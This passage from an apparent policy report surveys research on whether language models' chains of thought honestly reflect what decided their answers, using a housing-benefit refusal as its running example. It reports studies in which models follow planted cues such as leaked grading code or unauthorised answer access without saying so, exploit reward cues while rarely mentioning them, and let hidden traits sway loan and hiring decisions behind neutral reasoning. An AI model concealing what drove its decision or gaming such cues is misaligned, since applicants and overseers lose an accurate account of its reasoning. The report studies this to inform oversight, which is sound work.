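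The model's answer is often settled abruptly. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence in chains of thought from three mid-sized models. They kept only chains that greatly increased the model's confidence, so the text as a whole clearly helped. But one sentence usually raised confidence far more than any other. In GPT-OSS-20B's chains for one set of maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma, a Google model, often reached its answer after 13–23% of the text, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

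Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on olympiad-level problems. The model gave its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the decisive point, and in 95% when they came after it. When they altered half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so their conclusion that the later text has "little to no impact" is too strong.

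Zhao and colleagues found decorative steps scattered through the chains. On competition maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, one of the largest open-weight models, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps. Zhao and colleagues also found that later steps mattered more on average, while Scalena and colleagues found that later steps mattered less. The results probably differ because the tests did. A late step often restates the result, so it can restore the answer when the earlier numbers are wrong, even if the model did not need it when they were right.

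Words such as "wait" are not a reliable sign that the model is still working something out. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's chains on the recall questions showed reconsideration or sudden insight more than twice as often per step when the probe was less confident, which suggests that many of these moments were genuine. But they found no consistent link between these moments and nearby shifts in the probe's prediction. Scalena and colleagues also found plenty of hedging and rechecking after the answer had settled.

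### Text matters more when the task is hard

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut off the chains of thought of eight open-weight models at points where the answer seemed settled. This removed padding on simple questions, but real reasoning on questions that needed a lot of calculation.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) is the most direct study of the effect of question difficulty. Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. Their main model, Google's small Gemma-2-9B, followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of runs on school maths problems, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles.

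The initial comparison was not quite fair, because the errors in the school maths problems were altered numbers or operators, while the other errors were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore put false statements into the school maths problems, and the rate rose only to 6.5%. When they altered numbers in harder arithmetic, the rate was 64.5%. In a statistical model of all 28,584 runs, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%.

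The rate for the hard puzzles is probably too high, because the scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong. In a random sample, human reviewers found that the answer followed an error in the reasoning in 24% of the hard puzzles, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The reviewers still found a higher rate on the hard puzzles than on knowledge questions (15%) or school maths (none).

Difficulty here depends on the particular model and need not involve much reasoning. Among the knowledge subjects, Gemma followed the error least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in "global facts" (53.7%). Questions of fact usually require little reasoning. Gemma probably followed a confident false statement because it had no good answer of its own, so the test partly measures suggestibility.

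Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, showed the same pattern, but a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did not. It followed the error in 5.1% of runs on school maths, 2.7% on knowledge and 16.8% on hard puzzles. These low rates could mean that the model ignored its text or that it caught the error, and Jia and Mu could not reliably tell which. They used a language model to sort the runs, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for agencies, which are likely to be using reasoning models.

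Emmons and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2025. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises it as saying that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't perform well without it. There is good reason to expect this, because a model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token. If a problem takes more steps in sequence than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the answer has to depend on the text. But the text only has to contain those results, and it can leave out other influences on the answer, such as the caseworker's note.

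How much a task requires written reasoning may also explain some of the disagreement about whether larger models rely on it less. Lanham and colleagues found that they do, and Boppana and colleagues found much the same among DeepSeek models on recall questions. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models wrote fewer decorative steps, which contribute little to the answer, but they used maths problems and models trained to reason. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, cites Sathyanarayanan and colleagues' finding that the text's influence depends on how much calculation the task demands and how developers trained the model, rather than on the model's size. That fits most of these results, though nobody has tested all the factors together on the same models.

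### Where does agency work fall?

None of these experiments used agency files, so any answer is an inference from maths problems, exams and puzzles.

Comparing one income with one limit is easier than most school word problems, and a current model can almost certainly do it without writing anything down. Simple refusals like the one in the housing case are therefore where the written reasoning is least likely to affect the answer. Unfortunately, agencies have many simple files and the most reason to automate them. But a routine file may also involve irregular overtime, a lodger for part of the year and an allowance that depends on both. The model would then have to do several sums in order, and would be more likely to rely on what it had written.

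Complex rulemaking should fall nearer the hard end of the range of tasks. An agency deciding whether to require airbags has to weigh engineering evidence, costs and many public comments, which is far too much for a model to do in a single step. Its early summaries and estimates would almost certainly affect its later text. But officials may have already chosen the policy and asked the model only to write the justification. In that case the text cannot have produced the choice, however hard the subject is. A rule also contains many separate decisions, but the experiments measure one short answer at a time. A chain might produce the cost estimate and have no effect on the choice between airbags and seat belts.

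How much the answer depends on the written reasoning also changes when an agency upgrades its model. One model may need to write out the calculations to handle a file, while its successor may be able to handle the same file without them. The new model's chain of thought may read just as well, or better, but affect the result less.

Whether the model relied on its written reasoning matters to an applicant who finds a mistake in it. If step four gives the wrong income, correcting it could change the recommendation when the model relied on that step, but will change nothing when the model used the payslips instead. In the second case, a court might still send the refusal back over an error that didn't affect the recommendation, because under *Chenery* it judges a decision on the stated ground.

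### Looking inside the model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of the calculation that produces Claude 3.5 Haiku's outputs. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which ones contributed to each output. They then suppressed or replaced some of these features to check whether the output changed as expected.

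One of their examples was 36 + 59, the sum that Barez and colleagues cite. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. A sum near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

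The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95, and it described the school method of carrying the 1. But when they traced how it produced the 95 in that same conversation, they found the two parallel paths again. They think the model learned to describe addition from explanations people had written and learned to do addition through training on the answers, with nothing in that process connecting the two.

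The model in this example gave a one-word answer first and explained it when asked, so this is not evidence about chains of thought, which are written before the answer. The example is a good reason to distrust the explanation a housing officer gets when she asks a model why it refused someone.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which the reasoning came before the answer. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it did work from the square root of 64, as its text indicated. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. Their method could have missed one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. It also notes that a person needs several hours to analyse a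 prompt of a few dozen words, so a housing file would take far longer.

In the third case, the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match, which shows that the suggestion had determined the reasoning even though the reasoning was written before the final answer.

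An intervention test could easily miss that the model wrote the figure 0.8 only to reach the answer the prompt had suggested. If a researcher changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model would probably multiply by 5 and answer 3. The chain would then pass the test, because the answer depended on the written figure.

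## Does the written reasoning leave out what decided the case?

A chain of thought can produce the answer and still leave out what decided it, as the cosine example shows. To measure how often this happens, researchers give the model a cue, which is information in the prompt that points to a particular answer. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the model's text mentions the cue.

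### The planted-cue experiment

*Lie to Me* describes the usual procedure. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question without a cue and records the answer. She then asks it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, she keeps the case. If the model sticks to its answer or switches to some other option, she drops the case, because nothing suggests that the cue had any effect. Finally a reader, usually another language model, decides whether the text in each remaining case acknowledges the cue. The result is a conditional probability:

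admission rate = P(text acknowledges the cue | answer moved to the cued option)

The housing office could run this experiment by adding "refused last year" to 200 files that its model would otherwise approve. If 40 recommendations changed to refusal, and the text gave the earlier refusal as a reason in 10 of those, the admission rate would be 25%. The rate would exclude the 160 files whose recommendations did not change.

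Some answers change by chance, since a model does not always answer the same question in the same way. A text cannot acknowledge the influence of a cue that had none, so these cases make the rate look too low. The usual correction assumes that chance moves fall evenly on the other options. With four options, let p be the share of answers that move to the cued option and q the share that move to the two remaining ones. Chance alone would then send q/2 to the cued option, so the share of moves that the cue explains is

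α = 1 − q / (2p)

and the corrected rate is the observed rate divided by α. If 30% of answers move to the cued option and 6% to the other two, α is 0.9, and an observed rate of 27% becomes 30%.

Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* explains that this assumption fails when the cue points to the right answer. Researchers can only use such a cue on questions the model first got wrong, and the model often gets these right on a second attempt without any help. When Redwood, an AI safety organisation, asked these questions again without the cue, the models got about 41% of them right at least once. *CRoS* avoids the problem by using only cues that point to wrong answers, on questions the model can answer correctly by itself. Its questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the cued answer by chance.

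### The first results

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me*, they added features such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers, or an expert's supposed opinion. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that the design keeps the written reasoning roughly constant while the feature varies. If the answer still changes, the question must be affecting it in some way other than through the written reasoning.

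Turpin's experiments predate reasoning models. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of these in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and used six kinds of cue:

- **An opinion.** The user or a Stanford professor favours option X.
- **An earlier answer.** The conversation shows the model as having already chosen X.
- **A visual pattern.** A black square marks an option in each of ten worked examples, and marks X in the real question.
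- **Metadata.** Tags attached to the question list X as the answer.
- **Leaked grading code.** A few lines of a marking program accept only X.
- **Unauthorised access.** A message tells the model that it has gained access to a system, gives X as the correct answer, and leaves it to the model whether to use this.

In a housing file, a manager's opinion and an earlier refusal are obvious counterparts to the first two. A status field left by the office's software would be much like the metadata.

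*Lie to Me* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, which weakens the argument that a chain of thought leaves things out because it has to be short.

Training did not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model for correct answers, it admitted using the cues modestly more often, but the improvement then levelled off. When models learned during training to exploit the cues for reward, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

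### Newer models

*Lie to Me* repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 exam questions. Cues changed the answer in 10,276 text-based cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reader, the overall admission rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size and the length of its chains barely predicted its rate. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest chains and had the second-highest rate.

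How often the models acknowledged a cue depended heavily on its kind: 79.4% of cases for the unauthorised access, 77.7% for the leaked grading code, 69.9% for the metadata, 53.9% for the professor's opinion and only 35.5% for their own earlier answer. This is a problem for agencies because housing files seldom contain leaked answers but contain many opinions and earlier decisions by other people, which resemble the cues the models acknowledged least. The model's earlier answer is the closest of these cues to the caseworker's note, though the comparison is loose because "refused last year" records the office's decision and not the model's.

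DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the figure Chen and colleagues published. *Lie to Me* suggests that its cues were more explicit, its scoring was different, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

Redwood Research tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written in documents accompanying some of its models that they now used the cues too rarely for the test to work. Redwood found that every Claude model still followed them, though newer ones followed wrong cues less often than the older models had. OpenAI's newest models followed wrong cues unusually often and rarely mentioned them, whereas the earlier GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often. So newer models are not reliably more likely to mention the cues they follow. However, Redwood could read only summaries of the reasoning from these OpenAI models and the newest Claude models, which may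 account for some of the omissions. Humans designed the experiments and an automated research system ran them. The post gives a chance of around 85% that all its basic conclusions are right.

All 30 models admitted using a cue more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after Redwood dropped the questions that a model sometimes got right unaided.

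When the cue points to the right answer, there is usually also a sound argument for that answer, and the written reasoning can consist of that argument alone. This may be true of the housing file. If the income really is above the limit, the written reasoning can give that as the justification, and may be especially likely to leave out the note.

### Visible replies and retrieved documents

All these rates depend on which text the reader sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where one of the 12 open-weight models had followed the cue and searched the chain and the visible reply separately for words connected with the cue. Such words appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the chain in 55.4%, only in the reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An office that kept only the replies would have missed most of the acknowledgments.

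The keyword search probably overstates the share of chains that acknowledge the cue, because a long chain of thought may easily contain keywords such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent" for other reasons. But the gap between chain and reply is too large for this to explain fully. It also varied widely by model, from 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash to 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

How the cue reaches the model also matters. In an office, the model may fetch documents itself through a tool such as a file search, so the decisive fact may not appear in anything the officer typed. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted signs of a person's preferences, for example that the person was liberal or conservative. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message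 or, in identical words, in a document that a tool returned. The cue was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

Gema and colleagues took the answers that followed the preference and counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 open-weight models did this less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also did it less often with raw material than with a summary. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. A caseworker's note that a file search returns among other raw documents meets both unfavourable conditions.

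### Mentioning a factor or relying on it

Admission rates also depend on what counts as an admission. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases three ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a rate of 74.4%. When three language models judged the cases the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the cue was a reason for the answer, gave a rate of 69.7%.

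The two methods' scores differed most for the professor's opinion, at 97.3% with the search and panel and 53.9% with Sonnet. The models nearly always mentioned the professor. But in 883 of 2,034 cases, the search and panel counted an admission while Sonnet did not find that the chain presented the opinion as a reason for the answer. The reverse happened in two cases. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

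An example from Redwood shows why readers disagree. In the question, an 87-year-old woman refuses insulin and understands that she will die without it. DeepSeek-R1's chain contained a long argument that she was competent and that the hospital should respect her refusal (option C). It also mentioned several times that leaked grading code accepted only option B, asking a court to appoint a guardian. The chain ended in favour of C, but the model answered B. Its visible reply defended B as a way to get an independent evaluation of her capacity and did not mention the code. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the chain as an admission because the chain had cited the code while moving towards B. The older Claude 3 Opus did not, because the chain's argument was against using the code.

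The stricter standard is better for an agency, because a chain that summarises the housing file will often repeat "refused last year" along with everything else in it, without stating that the note decided the applicant's case. But the disagreement means that a published admission rate depends partly on how the chains were scored. The broad patterns depend less on the scoring. When Gema and colleagues used a second model as the judge, the rates were higher for every model they had tested, but the main findings were the same.

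### Is an incomplete text still informative?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, thinks researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from these experiments. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats a chain of thought as a scratchpad, which can be useful without listing every influence on the model's answer. The chain of thought should be most informative about reasoning that the model cannot do without writing it down.

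METR tested this with maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers, which made guessing impractical, and each prompt contained a clue to the answer. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer, while others required doing a calculation or solving a small puzzle. METR used a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, because they often did not otherwise.

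In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. When the clues were simple, the model often did not acknowledge them in its chain of thought. Even so, a second model, OpenAI's o3, could usually detect the use of a clue from the chain without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs with clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without.

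This is good evidence that complicated influences leave traces in the text, and it fits the finding that models depend more on their written reasoning when a task is hard. It is much less reassuring about the housing file, because a model can use "Refused last year" without working anything out. The detector also had an easier task than a housing officer would. A chain that reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without deriving it looks suspicious, but a comparison of income with the limit is a complete argument for refusal, so the officer would see nothing missing.

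In a test closer to the officer's position, Gema and colleagues had two other models try to detect whether an answer had adopted a planted preference. Seeing the chain of thought as well as the answer detectably helped GPT-5.6-Luna when the preference was planted in the user's message, but not when it came from a tool. It helped the older GPT-4o-mini in both cases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* offers a different defence, which is that if a text leaves out a cue only because it is incomplete, another text for the same question may include it. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 texts per question from three small models. The chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Google's Gemma but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference when the cue was the metadata or the black squares. Some omissions therefore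 seem to depend on which text the model happens to write, while others are systematic.

The 90% figure overstates how likely an applicant is to see the professor mentioned, because an applicant normally receives only one text. If every text had the same chance of mentioning the professor, a 13% chance would be enough to produce that figure across 16 texts, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of an unmentioned cue's effect can pass through the chain by changing what the model writes there, as in the cosine example. The text then helps produce the answer, but the applicant still does not learn why the text took that direction.

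### Good arguments for contradictory answers

A critic could reasonably object to experiments with planted cues on the grounds that real files do not contain hidden answer keys. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted cues. They asked whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, using comparisons such as the release dates of films and the locations of places. A model that answers "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both, has contradicted itself.

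The test used 4,834 pairs of questions, and each model answered each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

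In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that the comparison makes little sense for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered "no" again. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. A reader who saw only one of the arguments might accept it, but the two together suggest that something other than the stated geography was affecting the answer.

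A more innocent explanation is that the wording of a question may change which facts the model recalls. Each text could then accurately report what the model recalled, even though that recall is unreliable. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they found that the model's internal state already partly encoded the leaning before the reasoning began, and the changes in the cited facts looked systematic.

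The 0.04% and the 25% for the same model have different denominators, so the gap between them doesn't show that planted cues exaggerate the problem six-hundredfold. The 0.04% is a share of all pairs, including the great majority in which no hidden leaning had a large effect, while the 25% is a share of only the cases in which a cue changed the answer. A model that is very rarely swayed could score low on the first measure even if it failed to mention the influence nearly every time.

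### Decisions about people

Studies of hiring and lending come much closer to what agencies do. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. The prompts told the models not to discriminate, which worked well when the prompts were short and simple. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

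Bias appeared again when Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised CVs, listing membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The chains of thought justified the decisions in neutral terms, so a reader could not have detected the bias from them.

These researchers knew which traits to test, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for other traits. A language model read 30 applications and proposed traits that might affect the decision. For many applications, the software then wrote one version with more of the trait and one with less, and compared the decisions. It reported a trait if the difference was statistically significant and the written reasoning cited the trait as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Simply repeating a fact from the application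 did not count as citing it.

The search covered seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions tasks. Most reported effects were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, over 2,500 synthetic applications. For one applicant, a single sentence about religion turned a rejection into an approval. The finances were identical, but the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across the flipped decisions, the model cited religion in its written reasoning 12.4% of the time.

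Two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and favoured applicants with better English by slightly more. A benefits office should probably worry about these biases at least as much as about religious bias, because many of its applicants write informally or in a second language, and few people would think to test for them.

Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unmentioned biases because its texts discussed demographic traits far more often. Some of those texts described the trait as irrelevant, so a mention again did not prove that the model relied on the trait. Rewriting an application to change one trait can accidentally change others, and a quality check removed 42% of the candidate traits for problems like this. The size and direction of any one effect are therefore uncertain. The finding that the texts left out traits that changed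 decisions is much better supported, because it recurred across tasks and across different companies' models.

### What an omission proves

Suppose the housing office suspects that age decides 10% of its model's refusals, and it reads one refusal that does not mention age. How much should that reassure the office?

The answer depends on the admission rate, which is how often the written reasoning mentions a factor that decided the case. Suppose age decided 100 of 1,000 refusals and the admission rate is 25%, so the reasoning mentions age in 25 of those 100 cases. Assume for simplicity that it never mentions age in the other 900. Age then decided 75 of the 975 cases in which it isn't mentioned, so the omission lowers the probability only from 10% to 7.7%. With an admission rate of 90%, age would have decided 10 of 910 such cases, or 1.1%.

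In general, if π is the probability before reading the text and a is the admission rate,

P(age decided | text omits age) = π(1 − a) / (π(1 − a) + 1 − π)

An omission multiplies the odds by 1 − a. The table shows the result for several of the measured rates, starting from 10% each time.

| Model and text | Admission rate | Probability after an omission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, visible reply (Young) | 0% | 10.0% |
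| Claude Sonnet 4, religion in loan decisions (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues) | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues) | 25% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Chen and colleagues) | 39% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Sonnet as judge (Young) | 74.8% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, search and panel (Young) | 94.8% | 0.6% |

For DeepSeek-R1 alone, the probability left by the same omission could be 6.3% or 0.6%, depending on the experiment and the scoring method. None of these rates comes from a benefits office, and rates may differ greatly between factors. An office would have to measure the rate for each factor using its own model and files.

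The starting probability matters just as much, and an omission is least useful to offices that already have reason to be suspicious. If complaints or statistics had led the office to put the probability that age decided a case at 50%, an omission at a 25% admission rate would lower it only to 43%.

A mention is stronger evidence than an omission, but it is not conclusive either. Suppose the texts also wrongly give age as the reason in 2% of the 900 cases where it made no difference. That adds 18 false mentions to the 25 true ones, so age decided only 58% of the cases in which a text gives it as the reason.

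This assumes that someone has considered age as a possible factor. If nobody suspects a factor, such as the formality of an applicant's writing, the office has no starting probability that it affected the decision and no reason to notice that the written reasoning omits it.

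## Would the same case get the same reasons twice?

The housing office can also run the applicant's file again without changing anything. The model may refuse her on one run and grant the benefit on the next, or refuse her both times on different grounds. The output may also change if somebody rephrases the question or puts the payslips before the tenancy agreement, though neither change should affect it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this last requirement as f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model's output on a file x and g is any change that ought not to matter. They point out that many failures of this kind are hard or impossible to detect without comparing outputs. An applicant who receives only one letter cannot make that comparison.

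### Why the output varies

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks tokens at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance is involved. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, then at temperature T

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature makes the software more likely to pick the highest-scoring token, and at zero it always picks that token. At higher temperatures, the housing model might start a step with "The payslips" in one run and "The tenancy agreement" in another, and so check a different condition first in each run.

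Even at temperature zero the output can vary, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. This tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied, and the rest of the text may then differ. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different texts. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a close case, an applicant's result could therefore depend on how busy the provider's servers were.

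Long chains of thought give these differences more chances to change the output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on an olympiad qualifying exam had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations. The variation disappeared when they used 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format.

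Providers also update their systems without telling each customer. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, warns that such updates may undo its setting for repeatable output. OpenAI says it may change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. If an applicant asks for a review after six months, a different system may handle the case, even though nobody at the agency decided to change it.

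### How often do legal answers change?

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 cases in which US federal appeal judges had split two to one. They had o1 condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They then asked each of three models 20 times, at temperature zero, who should win. They counted a model as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. They could not set o1's temperature to zero, and it was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions they gave it.

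A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found none of the analyses unsound. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. The instability depended much more on the model than on the question. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, and the correlations between the models' stability were all below 0.2.

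These questions had divided experienced judges, so a routine housing file should give steadier results. The models are also old by now. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) ran a test of judgments about persuasion three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer every time on 89.8% of items, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so on 58.5%. An answer has fewer chances to change in three runs than in 20, so these figures probably overstate the models' consistency. In a task closer to an agency's work, *Street-Level AI* (2025) had two small models rank people for public resources by vulnerability. The correlation between independent runs ranged from near zero to moderate.

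In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) measured how wording affects models' answers. They asked 15 models about 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS device is a car "accessory", wording each question nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes" or reversed the order of the options, while others asked whether the customer was *not* covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer to all nine versions.

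That result slightly overstates the models' inconsistency, since one version contained a double negative that would confuse many people, and the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four most troublesome versions, the answers were unanimous only 33% of the time. Purushothama and colleagues warn that this inconsistency invites "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want. An official who wanted to refuse an applicant could do this, and the file would show only the last attempt.

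### The same verdict for different reasons

Most of these studies recorded only the answers, but *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) also compared the reasons. Four models checked whether 320 machine-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Each time, the model wrote a justification and then "yes" or "no". Shergadwala repeated every check 90 times at temperature zero, and the verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time.

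Shergadwala compared the justifications by extracting the main evidence from each, grouping those that matched, and calculating the share of runs in the largest group. That share was only 19% when the instruction was to stay within 200 words. The models gave different word counts for the same text, such as 185 and 192, but reached the same verdict. The share was above 90% when the models had to find particular skills or project examples in the text.

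On matters of judgment such as tone, the share ranged from 35% to 83%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the strict grouping could count one reason as two if it was worded differently. The word counts are harder to explain this way. Adding up a year of irregular payslips is similar to counting words, so a housing office might well get the same refusal several times with a different income in each.

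### What could an honest letter say?

Suppose the office runs the applicant's file through the model 20 times. The model recommends refusing the benefit in 17 runs and granting it in 3. Of the 17 refusals, 9 cite income above the limit, 5 cite residence outside the district and 3 cite missing papers.

Normally the office would run the file once, and the letter would contain whichever ground came up. If these shares are the true probabilities, about a quarter of pairs of applicants with identical files would get different outcomes (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5%). The chance that two refusals cite the same ground is

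(9² + 5² + 3²) / 17² = 115 / 289 ≈ 40%

"We refused you because your income is above the limit" would be honest if an officer had checked the income and refused on that ground. It would be misleading as an account of what the model does with this file, because 11 of the 20 runs did not cite income. Listing all three grounds unchecked would be no better, since no run relied on all three and they may conflict. For example, if the missing papers are the payslips, it is unclear how the model knew her income. The office could also report the count accurately, but the applicant would mostly learn that nobody had decided her case yet.

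So an officer has to check each ground against the file. If only the income ground is correct, 8 of the 17 refusals cited a false ground, and the letter should cite only income. If none is correct, the 3 runs that granted the benefit were right. If all three are correct, every refusal gave a true but incomplete reason, and the letter should give all three grounds.

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, shows how a letter can mislead an applicant by giving only one of several reasons for a refusal. The study wrote seven sets of rules as exact programs, including US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid, and had 20 models explain the refusals. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing both because it had too many assets and because it owned a suitable home. Google's Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. If the family brought its assets under the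 limit and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

Arunkumar tests whether changing the facts that an explanation cites could reverse the decision. If the grounds for a refusal have no fact in common, an explanation that gives only one of them fails even if it is accurate. When refusals had several grounds, explanations from five leading commercial models passed 92–99% of the time, and those from the smaller open models passed 23–70% of the time. Most of the open models did considerably better when asked for every rule that applied. Arunkumar recommends that letters name every reason or at least say that there is more than one.

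### Does instability show that the reasons are false?

The reasons written in the 20 runs could each be a faithful account of that run, even though they differed while the model and the file stayed the same. The recommendation depends on the file and the chain together, and the chain was different each time. In one run, the model may have looked at the payslips first and refused because of what it wrote about them, while in another it may have done the same with the tenancy agreement.

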